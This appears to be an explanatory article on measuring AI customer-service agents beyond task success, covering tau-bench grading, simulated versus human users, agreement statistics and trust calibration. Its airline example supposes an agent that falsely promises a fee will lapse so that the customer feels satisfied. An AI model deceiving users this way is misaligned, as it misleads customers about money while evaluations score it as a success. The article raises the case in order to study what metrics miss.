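# Measuring trust calibration, user satisfaction and conflict resolution in AI agents alongside task success

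## What task success leaves out

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that pursues a goal over several steps by exchanging messages with people and using software tools. It may look up an order, change a booking or issue a refund. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed grading method. The usual grade is task success, which means that the agent reached the required end state, as checked by a program or a fixed rubric. The people dealing with the agent care about the end state too, but they may also come away pleased or angry, trust the agent too much or too little, and accept a refusal or want to complain about it. A social measure is a score of how the interaction went between the parties, separate from task success.

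### How τ-bench grades an agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), the best-known benchmark for agents that deal with customers, first appeared in June 2024. It simulates two businesses, an online shop and an airline. Each has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy the agent must follow. The airline has 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks.

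A second language model, called a simulated user, plays the customer. Its instructions, which the agent never receives, specify the customer's identity, goal and preferences. The simulated user has access to the conversation but not to the agent's tool calls. When it has finished, it sends a stop marker and grading begins.

To pass a task, the agent must meet two conditions. The final database must be identical to the one the benchmark's designers worked out in advance, and the agent's messages must contain any facts the customer needed. In one task, a shopper wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only one of these is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both savings. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Everything else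 about the conversation can vary. This grading method requires each task to have exactly one correct outcome, so the designers ran a trial agent on their draft instructions, reviewed the results, and revised the instructions until they found no ambiguity.

A customer service agent handles the same kind of request many times over, so one success is weak evidence. Yao and colleagues therefore defined pass^k, the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of succeeding four times in a row. The older measure pass@k, common in tests of programming, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and for the same agent it is above 99%. To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and computes

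$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

With eight runs, six successes and k = 4, 15 of the 70 ways to pick four runs contain only successes, which gives 21%. The 41% figure assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. If the agent always solved four-fifths of the tasks and never solved the rest, its pass^4 would still be 80%. Real agents fall between these two cases. An 80% success rate is realistic. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reported in 2026 that leading models routinely exceed it on first attempts in the older domains.

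Later versions added criteria but kept the same kind of grading. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated user tools, such as a switch for a phone's airplane mode, so the agent has to talk the user through a repair. Its tasks can be graded on five criteria: the database check, the check for required information, tests of the final state ("is the phone connected?"), plain-language statements about what happened in the conversation, and a check that the expected actions were taken. In the new telecom domain, only the tests of the final state count.

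### One conversation, four scores

Suppose an airline customer wants to move her Friday flight to Saturday. The change costs $75, and policy lets the agent waive the fee only if the airline has rescheduled the flight, which it has not. She asks for a waiver anyway, and will keep her Friday seat if the agent refuses. The correct end state is therefore an unchanged reservation. The case and its fee rule are fictional, but the pattern comes from τ-bench, where in one airline task the agent must refuse to change a basic economy ticket and can offer to cancel and rebook instead.

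Suppose the agent looks up the booking, explains the rule and declines. The customer argues, calls the rule ridiculous, and keeps her Friday flight. The agent passes on task success. User satisfaction, her own rating of the interaction, might be two out of five. Trust is her belief that the agent will perform well, reliance is her acting on what it tells her, and calibration is how closely either one matches the agent's reliability, case by case. Trust calibration looks better than satisfaction here, because she acted on the agent's account of the fee and the account was true. Showing that her trust is well calibrated would also require cases in which the agent is wrong and she doubts it. Conflict resolution, the movement of parties with opposed aims towards an outcome they accept, is partial, since she gave up her demand but resents doing so.

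Small changes to the agent's conduct rearrange the scores. The entries below are illustrative.

| What the agent does | Task success | Satisfaction | Does her reliance fit the facts? | Conflict resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and explains the rule | Pass | 2 of 5 | Yes | Partial |
| Waives the fee against policy | Fail | 5 of 5 | No, if the airline later bills her | Full for her, none for the airline |
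| Refuses, but tells her falsely that the fee lapses the day before departure | Pass | 4 of 5 | No | Full, until Thursday |
| Sends no reply at all | Pass | 1 of 5 | Nothing to rely on | None |

The false promise is hard to detect because the database is correct, the customer is satisfied and the dispute appears to be over, yet she has been misled about money. Only a measure that compares what she now believes with what is true would catch it. Satisfaction and task success diverge in measured conversations as well as in invented ones.

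Yao and colleagues conceded part of this at the outset, noting that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for a good episode, because an agent could, for instance, process a return without first asking the customer to confirm it. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) followed this up in *Beyond Task Completion* by auditing τ-bench conversations. They separate what an agent reads, what it changes and what it tells the user, then compare these with one another and with the policy. They check whether the agent reported the retrieved data accurately, stated the policy correctly, obeyed the policy, did what it said it had done, respected the user's stated wishes and answered her questions. A success that fails any of these six checks counts as a failure. The false promise would fail the check on stating the policy correctly. They also count the user's messages as a rough measure of effort, since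 τ-bench gives a success after twenty turns the same credit as one after three.

Such questions are hard to answer with a program, so Cao and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that scores a transcript against a rubric. They gave it the policy and the correct solution along with the transcript. They checked 150 of its assessments by hand and confirmed 134.

Benchmarks have a good reason to leave the manner of a conversation out of the grade, because rewarding a convincing tone rewards false promises as well as honest explanations. Sierra's announcement of *τ²-bench*, the second version of the benchmark, listed rewards for finishing a task "smoothly, politely, and efficiently" as future work. The banking tasks in Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, are still graded on whether the agent made the correct updates to the database, and explicitly not on how polished the conversation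 sounds. This prevents a polished tone from raising the grade, but it also means that the first and third rows of the table get the same grade.

### Social intelligence, tested and perceived

Social measures are often grouped as "social intelligence", which can mean two things. One is performance on a test. *Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) defines social intelligence as the ability to achieve objectives while communicating over time with other agents whose interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Its agents play five games in groups of two to five. In one, the players share a fishery that collapses if they all take too much; in another, they form alliances and eliminate each other. Every round, the players exchange private messages, predict one another's moves and then act. Their payoffs are used to calculate a rating like those in chess. Other tests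 give credit for a wider range of things. SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social scenarios, has seven scores.

Task success also leaves out users' impressions of an agent. Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 US adults for *When Should AI Read the Room?*, which treats social intelligence as something users perceive in an agent. When asked what makes an agent seem socially intelligent, respondents most often named managing the flow of a conversation, followed by humanlike communication. Fewer than a quarter mentioned competence at the task.

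An agent can have either without the other because they are judged on different evidence. A rating in the games rests on payoffs over hundreds of matches, which no single partner observes, and an agent can earn it partly by betraying an ally at the right moment. A user judges from one conversation, mostly from its surface, and in a case like the airline's she can't see the policy or the database. Of the two agents that refused, she would probably find the one that made the false promise more socially skilled. Mathur and colleagues argue more generally that an agent can satisfy a benchmark without users recognizing it as socially intelligent, and that users can credit social skills to an agent whose test performance is brittle. They recommend measuring both the behaviour that users notice and the abilities that users infer from it.

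*The SURE Framework*, by Hernandez, Cutrell and colleagues, divides social intelligence into sensing a user's state, understanding their beliefs and intentions, remembering their preferences, and engaging with suitable timing and tone. A test could score the first three against known answers, but the fourth is hard to define without asking someone how the timing and tone came across.

### What makes a score worth having

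"Reliability" has two easily confused meanings in this field. An agent's reliability is how dependably it performs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide it into consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm that failures do. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, as when a transcript gets the same score twice or several survey questions about the same quality get similar answers. Researchers usually measure the consistency of survey answers with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the answers become more strongly correlated. Mathur and colleagues report an alpha of 0.90 for their eight questions about perceived social intelligence.

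A score has construct validity if it measures the quality it is named after. A score can be perfectly repeatable and still lack construct validity, as happened with τ-bench. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that does nothing. It passed 38% of the original airline tasks, because doing nothing leaves the database unchanged, just as a correct refusal does. Its pass^k was 38% for every k, so its results were perfectly consistent. The last row of the table describes this agent's behavior, where an airline customer gets no reply.

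Errors in the answer key also make task success a less valid measure. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page, lists problems with grading or specification in 24 of the 50 tasks. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers the remaining 26, some of the discarded keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. Sierra has since incorporated corrections to the older domains. Most social measures are judged against task success, so it needs as much scrutiny as they do.

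Correlation measures how closely two scores rise and fall together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no consistent relation) to 1 (they move in perfect step). Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line fits the relation, while Spearman's compares only rank orders. In the survey by Mathur and colleagues, the belief that agents are socially intelligent had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with the belief that they recognize emotions and 0.37 with the belief that they act with purpose. Two sets of scores can correlate highly even if one is consistently higher than the other. If simulated users always rated a conversation two points higher than real customers did, the two sets of ratings would correlate perfectly.

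Someone choosing between agents may only need to know how they rank. A score has ranking validity if it puts agents in the same order as a trusted outcome measure. In the retail tasks that Cao and colleagues audited, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% on plain task success. When they counted only successes that passed all six of their checks, Kimi led by 27% to 16%. If the stricter count is the trusted measure, plain task success ranked the two agents in the wrong order.

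Often one of the two quantities is a yes or no, such as whether the agent succeeded, and then the usual statistic is AUC ("area under the curve"). Rabanser and colleagues describe it as the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher score. Suppose three successful conversations earned satisfaction ratings of 5, 4 and 2, and two failed ones earned 3 and 1. The success has the higher rating in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. Shoresh and colleagues use AUC to measure how well an agent's overall rating predicts which of two players will do better in a game, and get 0.67. Like correlation, AUC ignores levels, so halving every rating would not change it.

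When people or LLM judges do the scoring, an evaluator also has to know whether they agree, and the raw percentage flatters them. Say two raters each mark 90 of 100 conversations as resolved. Even if they marked at random in those proportions, they would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement, $p_e$, from the observed agreement, $p_o$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

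If the raters agree on 90 conversations, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is much less impressive than 90%. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with more than two raters and with missing ratings, and on a numerical scale it can count a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5. The two people who sorted the free-text answers for Mathur and colleagues reached 0.87 on one question and 0.89 on the other.

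Shoresh and colleagues compared two LLM judges on 25,847 scores from 0 to 3 and reported their agreement without correcting for chance. The judges matched exactly 54% of the time and came within a point of each other 81% of the time. Two judges choosing scores uniformly at random would come within a point 62.5% of the time, so the 81% is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Even a high kappa, which corrects for chance, wouldn't show that the scores were valid. Two judges who had only the transcript of the airline conversation could easily agree that the agent that made the false promise was warm and helpful, because neither would have the policy to check the promise against.

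## Choosing the people or simulated users the agent is tested with

A transcript depends on the customer as much as on the agent. A conversation is shorter and more pleasant when the customer is patient and gives her booking number unasked than when she is irritable and has lost it. Before scoring anything, the evaluator therefore has to decide whether the customers will be live users with their own needs, recruited people playing a role, or simulated users.

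Only live users show how customers treat an agent when their own money or plans are at stake. But agents are hardest to compare with live users, because each user brings a different request, nobody has worked out the correct end state in advance, and a bad agent harms real customers before the evaluator knows it is bad. The differences between requests average out only over many conversations. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) ranked nine agents by real users' satisfaction, using about 1,000 sessions per agent.

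An evaluator can give recruited people the same tasks, each with a known correct outcome, and get both task success and social measures from the same conversation. But this takes a lot of participants' time. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four τ-bench tasks. At that pace, one pass through the benchmark's 165 tasks takes about 26 hours of participants' time per agent, and the eight passes in the earlier pass^k example take more than 200. Role-players also don't show how someone who really wants a refund behaves. They may care less than a customer would, and they can misread their instructions, which a real customer doesn't need.

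Simulated users cost little and can repeat a task hundreds of times overnight. Their results support claims about how agents perform with the simulator used, but tests with people are needed to find out whether those claims extend to them.

### The same tasks with people and with simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one above, is the most direct test. It compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The participants, all living in the United States, read the customer's instructions beside a chat window, played the customer, typed a stop command and filled in a survey. Three separate groups of participants each covered every task, which also showed how much people differ from one another.

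Zhou and colleagues compared behaviour on four dimensions. Communication style covers such things as politeness and the length of messages. Information pattern is how much the user reveals and how early. Clarification covers questions, hedging and expressions of doubt, and error reaction covers emotion, accusations and changes of approach. Word lists and text patterns supply the counts. If M is the simulator's figure on one count and H is the figure for people, the score is

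$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of 48. Turns of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7. Each dimension's score, D1 to D4, is the average of the counts within it.

The User-Sim Index (USI) combines these with two other comparisons. One sorts the tasks into five bands of difficulty and takes the average gap between the agent's success with the simulator and its success with people, weighted by the number of tasks in each band. This is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The other is the mean absolute error (MAE) between the model's survey ratings and people's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The index is the plain average of all six:

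$$\text{USI} = \frac{D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 - \text{ECE}) + 100(1 - \text{MAE})}{6}$$

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. DeepSeek's 76.0 is an average of six widely varying scores, including 87.6 for error reaction and 45.1 for communication style. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much smaller and older Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8.

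The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". For example, their transcripts include a task in which the customer wants to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answers a request for her details in full sentences, and the return is done in three turns. The human participant types a name and postcode, runs into an authentication error, is unsure which order it was, and takes eight turns.

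The simulators may not account for all of the 14-point difference. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40% of those with simulators. Any customer service agent has to handle some of these human errors. Others probably occurred because participants were working to a script, which would make the human baseline lower than it would be with real customers. Screening participants may have raised it. Zhou and colleagues used an LLM judge to discard poor role-play, and in a check on 51 conversations it rejected 6 of the 40 that a human reader had accepted. If the participants in those 6 were terse or careless, the people who remained were easier to deal with than the full group.

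### What an agreeable customer hides

An easy customer inflates an agent's task success score and can leave social measures with nothing to measure. One human participant told the agent "This is ridiculous" and asked why it couldn't just waive the fees, like the airline customer in the earlier example. Simulators tended to redirect politely instead. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people. (These figures cover all turns, so they include changes that no error prompted.) If a simulated customer accepts a refusal with thanks, the conversation stays calm whether the agent explains the fee rule or curtly repeats it. Conflict resolution then can't be scored because there was no conflict, and if satisfaction ratings cluster near the top, they can't distinguish between agents.

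Zhou, Hsu and colleagues give an example of the second problem. A user wanted a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. The simulated user called both agents' results "perfect", although one agent delivered image files for the logo and banner and the other delivered only text prompts to paste into an image generator elsewhere.

Newer simulators can fail differently, by pushing back more often than real users do, whether or not the assistant has disagreed with them. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared users' actual next messages with simulated ones in real chatbot conversations where the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while GPT-6 Luna, simulating the users, pushed back 27.1% of the time in each case.

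Pushback did depend on whether the assistant was right, as rated by an LLM judge. After an endorsement, Luna pushed back 16% of the time when the assistant's position was correct and 58% when it was incorrect, compared with 7% and 12% for real users. In some conversations, the simulator disputed the claim it was supposed to hold. This matters for trust calibration because a simulated user that spots false statements people would believe makes over-trust look rarer than it is.

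Huang found that other simulators were closer to people in this respect. On a smaller sample, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements. These rates were about twice those of people, but like people, it pushed back more often when challenged. An evaluator therefore has to check both how often a simulator objects and what makes it object.

Simulated users often supply ratings as well as messages, and their ratings tend to be too lenient. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 answer the participants' survey about the same conversations. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the participants did, which is more than half the range of that three-option question. It rated willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, but its rating of task completion was slightly lower than theirs, by 0.15. Because the bias changes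 size and direction from question to question, subtracting a constant would not correct it. τ-bench's automatic reward is no substitute, since it barely tracked people's ratings of quality either.

An LLM judge is also a poor way to check whether a simulator is realistic. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (Veyret, Brabant and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to score customers' coherence in technical support chats. Real customers averaged 4.52, while customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini itself averaged 4.98. In blind comparisons, human raters found the real customers slightly more coherent and judged GPT-4o-mini's conversations the least realistic of all.

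### Which people a simulator stands in for

The choice of simulator can change an agent's score. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This difference of nearly 9 points is larger than the 7-point gap between Mistral-Large-3 and Kimi-K2-Thinking in the retail audit described earlier. Scores from different simulators therefore can't be compared directly.

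Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, mostly about 40 per group. Each person did four tasks from a set of 18 retail tasks that covered six levels of difficulty equally. The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age bands. Participants elsewhere were all aged 18 to 34. The calibration error below is again the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rate with people and its success rate with simulators.

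| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent's success rate did not differ statistically significantly between countries, but it did between the two American dialects, and that gap grew with age. Among people over 55, the agent succeeded on 52.1% of Standard American English speakers' tasks and 33.4% of AAVE speakers' tasks, although only 22 AAVE speakers were in this age group.

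Part of the calibration error comes from the way the tasks were sorted. A task's difficulty level was its success rate over five simulated runs. Some tasks will have failed all five runs by chance, and would do better in any new run, with people or with simulators. This effect alone would make simulators appear to underestimate success on the hardest tasks, where the agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. It can't explain the difference between dialects, because every group was compared with the same simulated runs. With equal numbers of tasks at each level, average simulated success was 50%, which is almost exactly the result for speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 points too high for speakers of AAVE. Testing with the simulator alone would not have shown that the agent served AAVE speakers worse.

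### Simulating a decision to rely

Reliance is harder to simulate than conversation, because the evaluator needs to know how often people act on what an agent tells them. The Rel-A.I. experiment measured this with 50 people. They saw a question and the opening of an agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", with the rest hidden, and chose whether to use the answer or look it up themselves. The published results are 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of five subjects and three strengths of wording.

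Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave language models the same 90 questions as people. People had relied on 83–90% of answers with confident wording, 50–60% with moderate wording and 6–15% with doubtful wording. The model closest to people, Mistral Small, relied on 33–53%, 24–45% and 7–15% respectively. Like people, it relied less on answers with less confident wording. It roughly matched people on doubtful answers but relied on confident ones about half as often. Across the 15 rates, it differed from people by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

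The models reproduced the order of the 15 conditions better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.84 for Mistral Small and 0.87 for the larger Qwen 72B. A rule that uses only the average rate for each strength of wording and ignores the subject does better still, at 0.94. A simulator might have improved on that rule by predicting the differences between subjects, but Mistral Small's predictions of those differences were off by 8.3 points on average. Assuming no differences gives an error of 4.6, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with 50 new people would give about 3.5.

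The simulators reproduced the finding that confident wording increases reliance, but not the size of the increase or which subjects it applied to. Wang and Hu tested only open models of up to 72 billion parameters, all old by the end of 2026, and the original experiment's individual choices are not public. A current frontier model might do better, but until someone shows that it does, a rate of reliance measured with simulated users is not evidence of how much people rely on an agent.

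### Whether better prompting helps

Poor instructions may explain why these simulators are too polite and reveal too much. To test this, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a new prompt on 50 tasks, instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with polite words | 11% | 44% | 28% |
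| Share of all words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Expected calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and early disclosure moved towards the human figures, but uncertainty overshot them. Emotion, which had matched people exactly, fell by half despite the instruction to show frustration. The index dropped by 6.3 points. This test used one prompt with one model, so a better prompt may exist, but other attempts also had mixed results. When Seshadri and colleagues capped polite phrases at one or two per conversation, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of AAVE and 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Telling the simulator that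 it was a named person from Mumbai, Nairobi or Lagos improved the fit for India by 7.9 points, worsened it for Kenya by 8.6 and hardly changed it for Nigeria.

Huang tried adding real users' replies from similar situations to the prompt. This brought Luna's overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but it still objected as often to endorsements as to challenges. A second prompt told Luna to use only what the user had shown they knew and to react to whether the assistant agreed. The difference in pushback between challenges and endorsements rose to 12 points, close to the 10 points for real users in that sample. However, Luna still disputed about half of the challenges that only someone who knew more than the user should have found wrong.

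Training a model on real conversations is the main alternative. Veyret and colleagues trained one with only half a billion parameters on about 88,000 support chats from a telecommunications company, and raters could barely tell its conversations from real ones. A company with its own archive of chats could do the same. Training doesn't guarantee good results, though. The four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues compared scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index. The agent's success with them was below the human baseline, which they attributed to trouble following the task instructions. A simulator that sounds human also won't necessarily give useful ratings, but training can help with ratings too. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), trained simulators' ratings correlated better with those of real users than prompted simulators' ratings did, in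 conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents.

### Checking a simulated ranking with people

An unrealistic simulator may still rank agents in the same order as real users do, so realism and ranking validity need separate checks. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues had six simulators rank nine agents that real users had already ranked. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs ordered as real users ordered them minus the share ordered the opposite way. The best simulator scored 0.67, which means it ordered about 30 of the 36 pairs correctly. The simulator whose behaviour most resembled real users' scored 0.44, or about 26 correct pairs.

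Measures of realism can also miss faults in a simulator. The same team planted ten faults in one, such as approving broken work, stopping early or favouring one agent, and tested whether existing measures gave the faulty versions lower scores. A behavioural index adapted from Zhou and colleagues detected none of the faults, while the team's own measures detected all ten, though the team had also designed the faults. Simulators can work better on narrow tasks. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make charts, reports a correlation of 0.86 between results with a GPT-5-mini simulator and human ratings.

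Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks.

1. Run every agent on every task with at least two simulators from different developers, and report each simulator's results separately. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), assistants trained with one simulator did worse with unfamiliar ones, much as they did with people. A ranking that changes between simulators is unlikely to be safe with people. One that doesn't change may still rest on habits the simulators share.

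2. Divide the tasks by domain and difficulty, and draw some from each group. Judge difficulty by results pooled over all the agents and simulators, to limit the effect of luck in a few runs. If the evaluation includes social measures, make sure that the sample has plenty of tasks in which the agent must refuse something, because that is where people get annoyed.

3. Recruit people for the agents whose order matters, assign them to agents at random, and give them the same instructions as the simulators. Let them fill in the ratings themselves. Report their language, dialect, age and country. If any of their conversations go into improving a simulator, use different people to check it.

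4. Decide the number of conversations from the size of the difference that matters. For two agents that each succeed about 65% of the time, 60 conversations per agent give a margin of error of roughly 17 points on the difference between them, and 200 give about 9.

5. Compare the rankings separately for task success and for each social measure, and report whether the order held, reversed or remained unclear. Suppose one agent leads another by 8 points with both simulators and by 3 points with people, on 200 conversations each. The human result is compatible with a lead of 12 points and with a deficit of 6, so the report should call the order unresolved.

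## Measuring trust calibration

Complete trust in what an agent says about fees helps a customer only if the agent is always right about fees. A higher average trust rating from test users is therefore not necessarily a better result.

A lot of later work on AI builds on the account of trust calibration in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). In that account, trust matters when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People tend to rely on automation they trust, but an operator may not use a trusted system if there is no time to switch it on or if using it takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty showed overtrust when they failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course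 for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators showed distrust when they rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

Trust can be right on average and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose the airline's agent is right about baggage 95% of the time and about fees 65% of the time, and customers ask about both equally often. A customer who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right has the correct average, but she trusts the baggage answers too little and the fee answers too much. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks functional specificity, because she trusts the system as a whole instead of judging each function separately. They also want trust to have good resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust.

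A rise in average trust is therefore an improvement only if people trusted the agent too little before. Flattery, which a later section covers, can raise trust without making the agent more reliable.

Questionnaires also predict behaviour only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much participants said they relied on an AI system had a correlation of 0.43 with how often they followed its recommendations, so their answers account for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less, as one would expect if they were checking its recommendations.

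One problem with trust questionnaires is that a single rating has to cover many situations. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about plausible but false statements by chatbots. Among those who used chatbots, 49% said such errors had not changed their trust, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a large one. One participant trusted the information completely when errors were acceptable, but only "70-80%" when it had to be correct. A single rating on a seven-point scale can't record both levels of trust. Questionnaires can still help explain behaviour, such as why someone stopped using an agent, but they can't replace a record of that behaviour.

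### Estimating the agent's reliability

Before judging whether people trust an agent too much or too little, the evaluator needs to know how reliable the agent is on the same kinds of request and with the same kinds of people. Agents often succeed more with simulated users than with people, so if reliability were measured with simulated users, people with accurate expectations would seem to trust the agent too little.

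A success rate also leaves out whether anyone could learn when to trust the agent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task, using the 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after the faulty ones were removed and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that browse the web and handle files. They define outcome consistency as

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \text{average over tasks of }(2s - 1)^2$$

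where s is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded on a task. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Four successes in five runs score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Customers can learn to avoid an agent's fixed weaknesses, but an agent that fails now and then on everything gives them little to learn from. Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models.

If failures are irregular, the agent's own confidence may be the best warning a user gets. People do act on it, as the Rel-A.I. experiment showed. Rabanser and colleagues had each agent rate its confidence after finishing a task, and compared the rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Their calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success among tasks with similar confidence. They measure discrimination, the ability to tell successes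 from failures, by AUC. The Brier score combines the two:

$$\text{Brier score} = 1 - \text{average over tasks of }(\text{confidence} - \text{outcome})^2$$

Suppose two agents each succeed on 80 of 100 tasks. The first states 80% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the 20 wrong results, and its Brier score is 0.84. The second states 90% confidence on the tasks it gets right and 40% on those it gets wrong. Its calibration score is only 0.84, but its Brier score is 0.96, and it is easier to trust correctly because a user who checked every result below 50% would catch all the failures.

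Recent models are noticeably better calibrated. Their discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. A user who relies on these agents' stated confidence would therefore trust them about the right amount overall, but would still have trouble deciding which results to check on open-ended tasks. Errors in the answer key also distort these scores. If the key is wrong, an agent that is right and confident looks overconfident, and so does a user who believed it.

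### Comparing decisions before and after advice

The standard way to observe reliance comes from research on advice. It has three steps, and the evaluator knows the correct answer throughout.

1. The person answers a question alone.
2. She sees the AI's answer.
3. She gives a final answer, keeping her first one or changing it.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) explain why the first step matters in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. If someone ends up with the same wrong answer as the AI, the AI may have misled her, or she may have held that answer all along. Only her first decision shows which of these happened. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) sets out the four outcomes that show reliance or its absence, following a 2023 scheme by Schemmer and colleagues. The last column gives counts for an invented group of participants.

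| First decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 45 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 24 |

Two proportions summarise the table. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which people switched to the right answer, out of those where they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which they kept their answer, out of those where they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

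$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{person wrong, AI right}} = \frac{45}{60} = 0.75$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{person right, AI wrong}} = \frac{16}{40} = 0.40$$

Both measures would be 1 if people always recognised which answer was right. This group accepts good advice three times out of four but gives up a correct answer in 24 of 40 cases, so it over-relies on the advice. It ends with 61 correct answers, only one more than if it had accepted all the advice.

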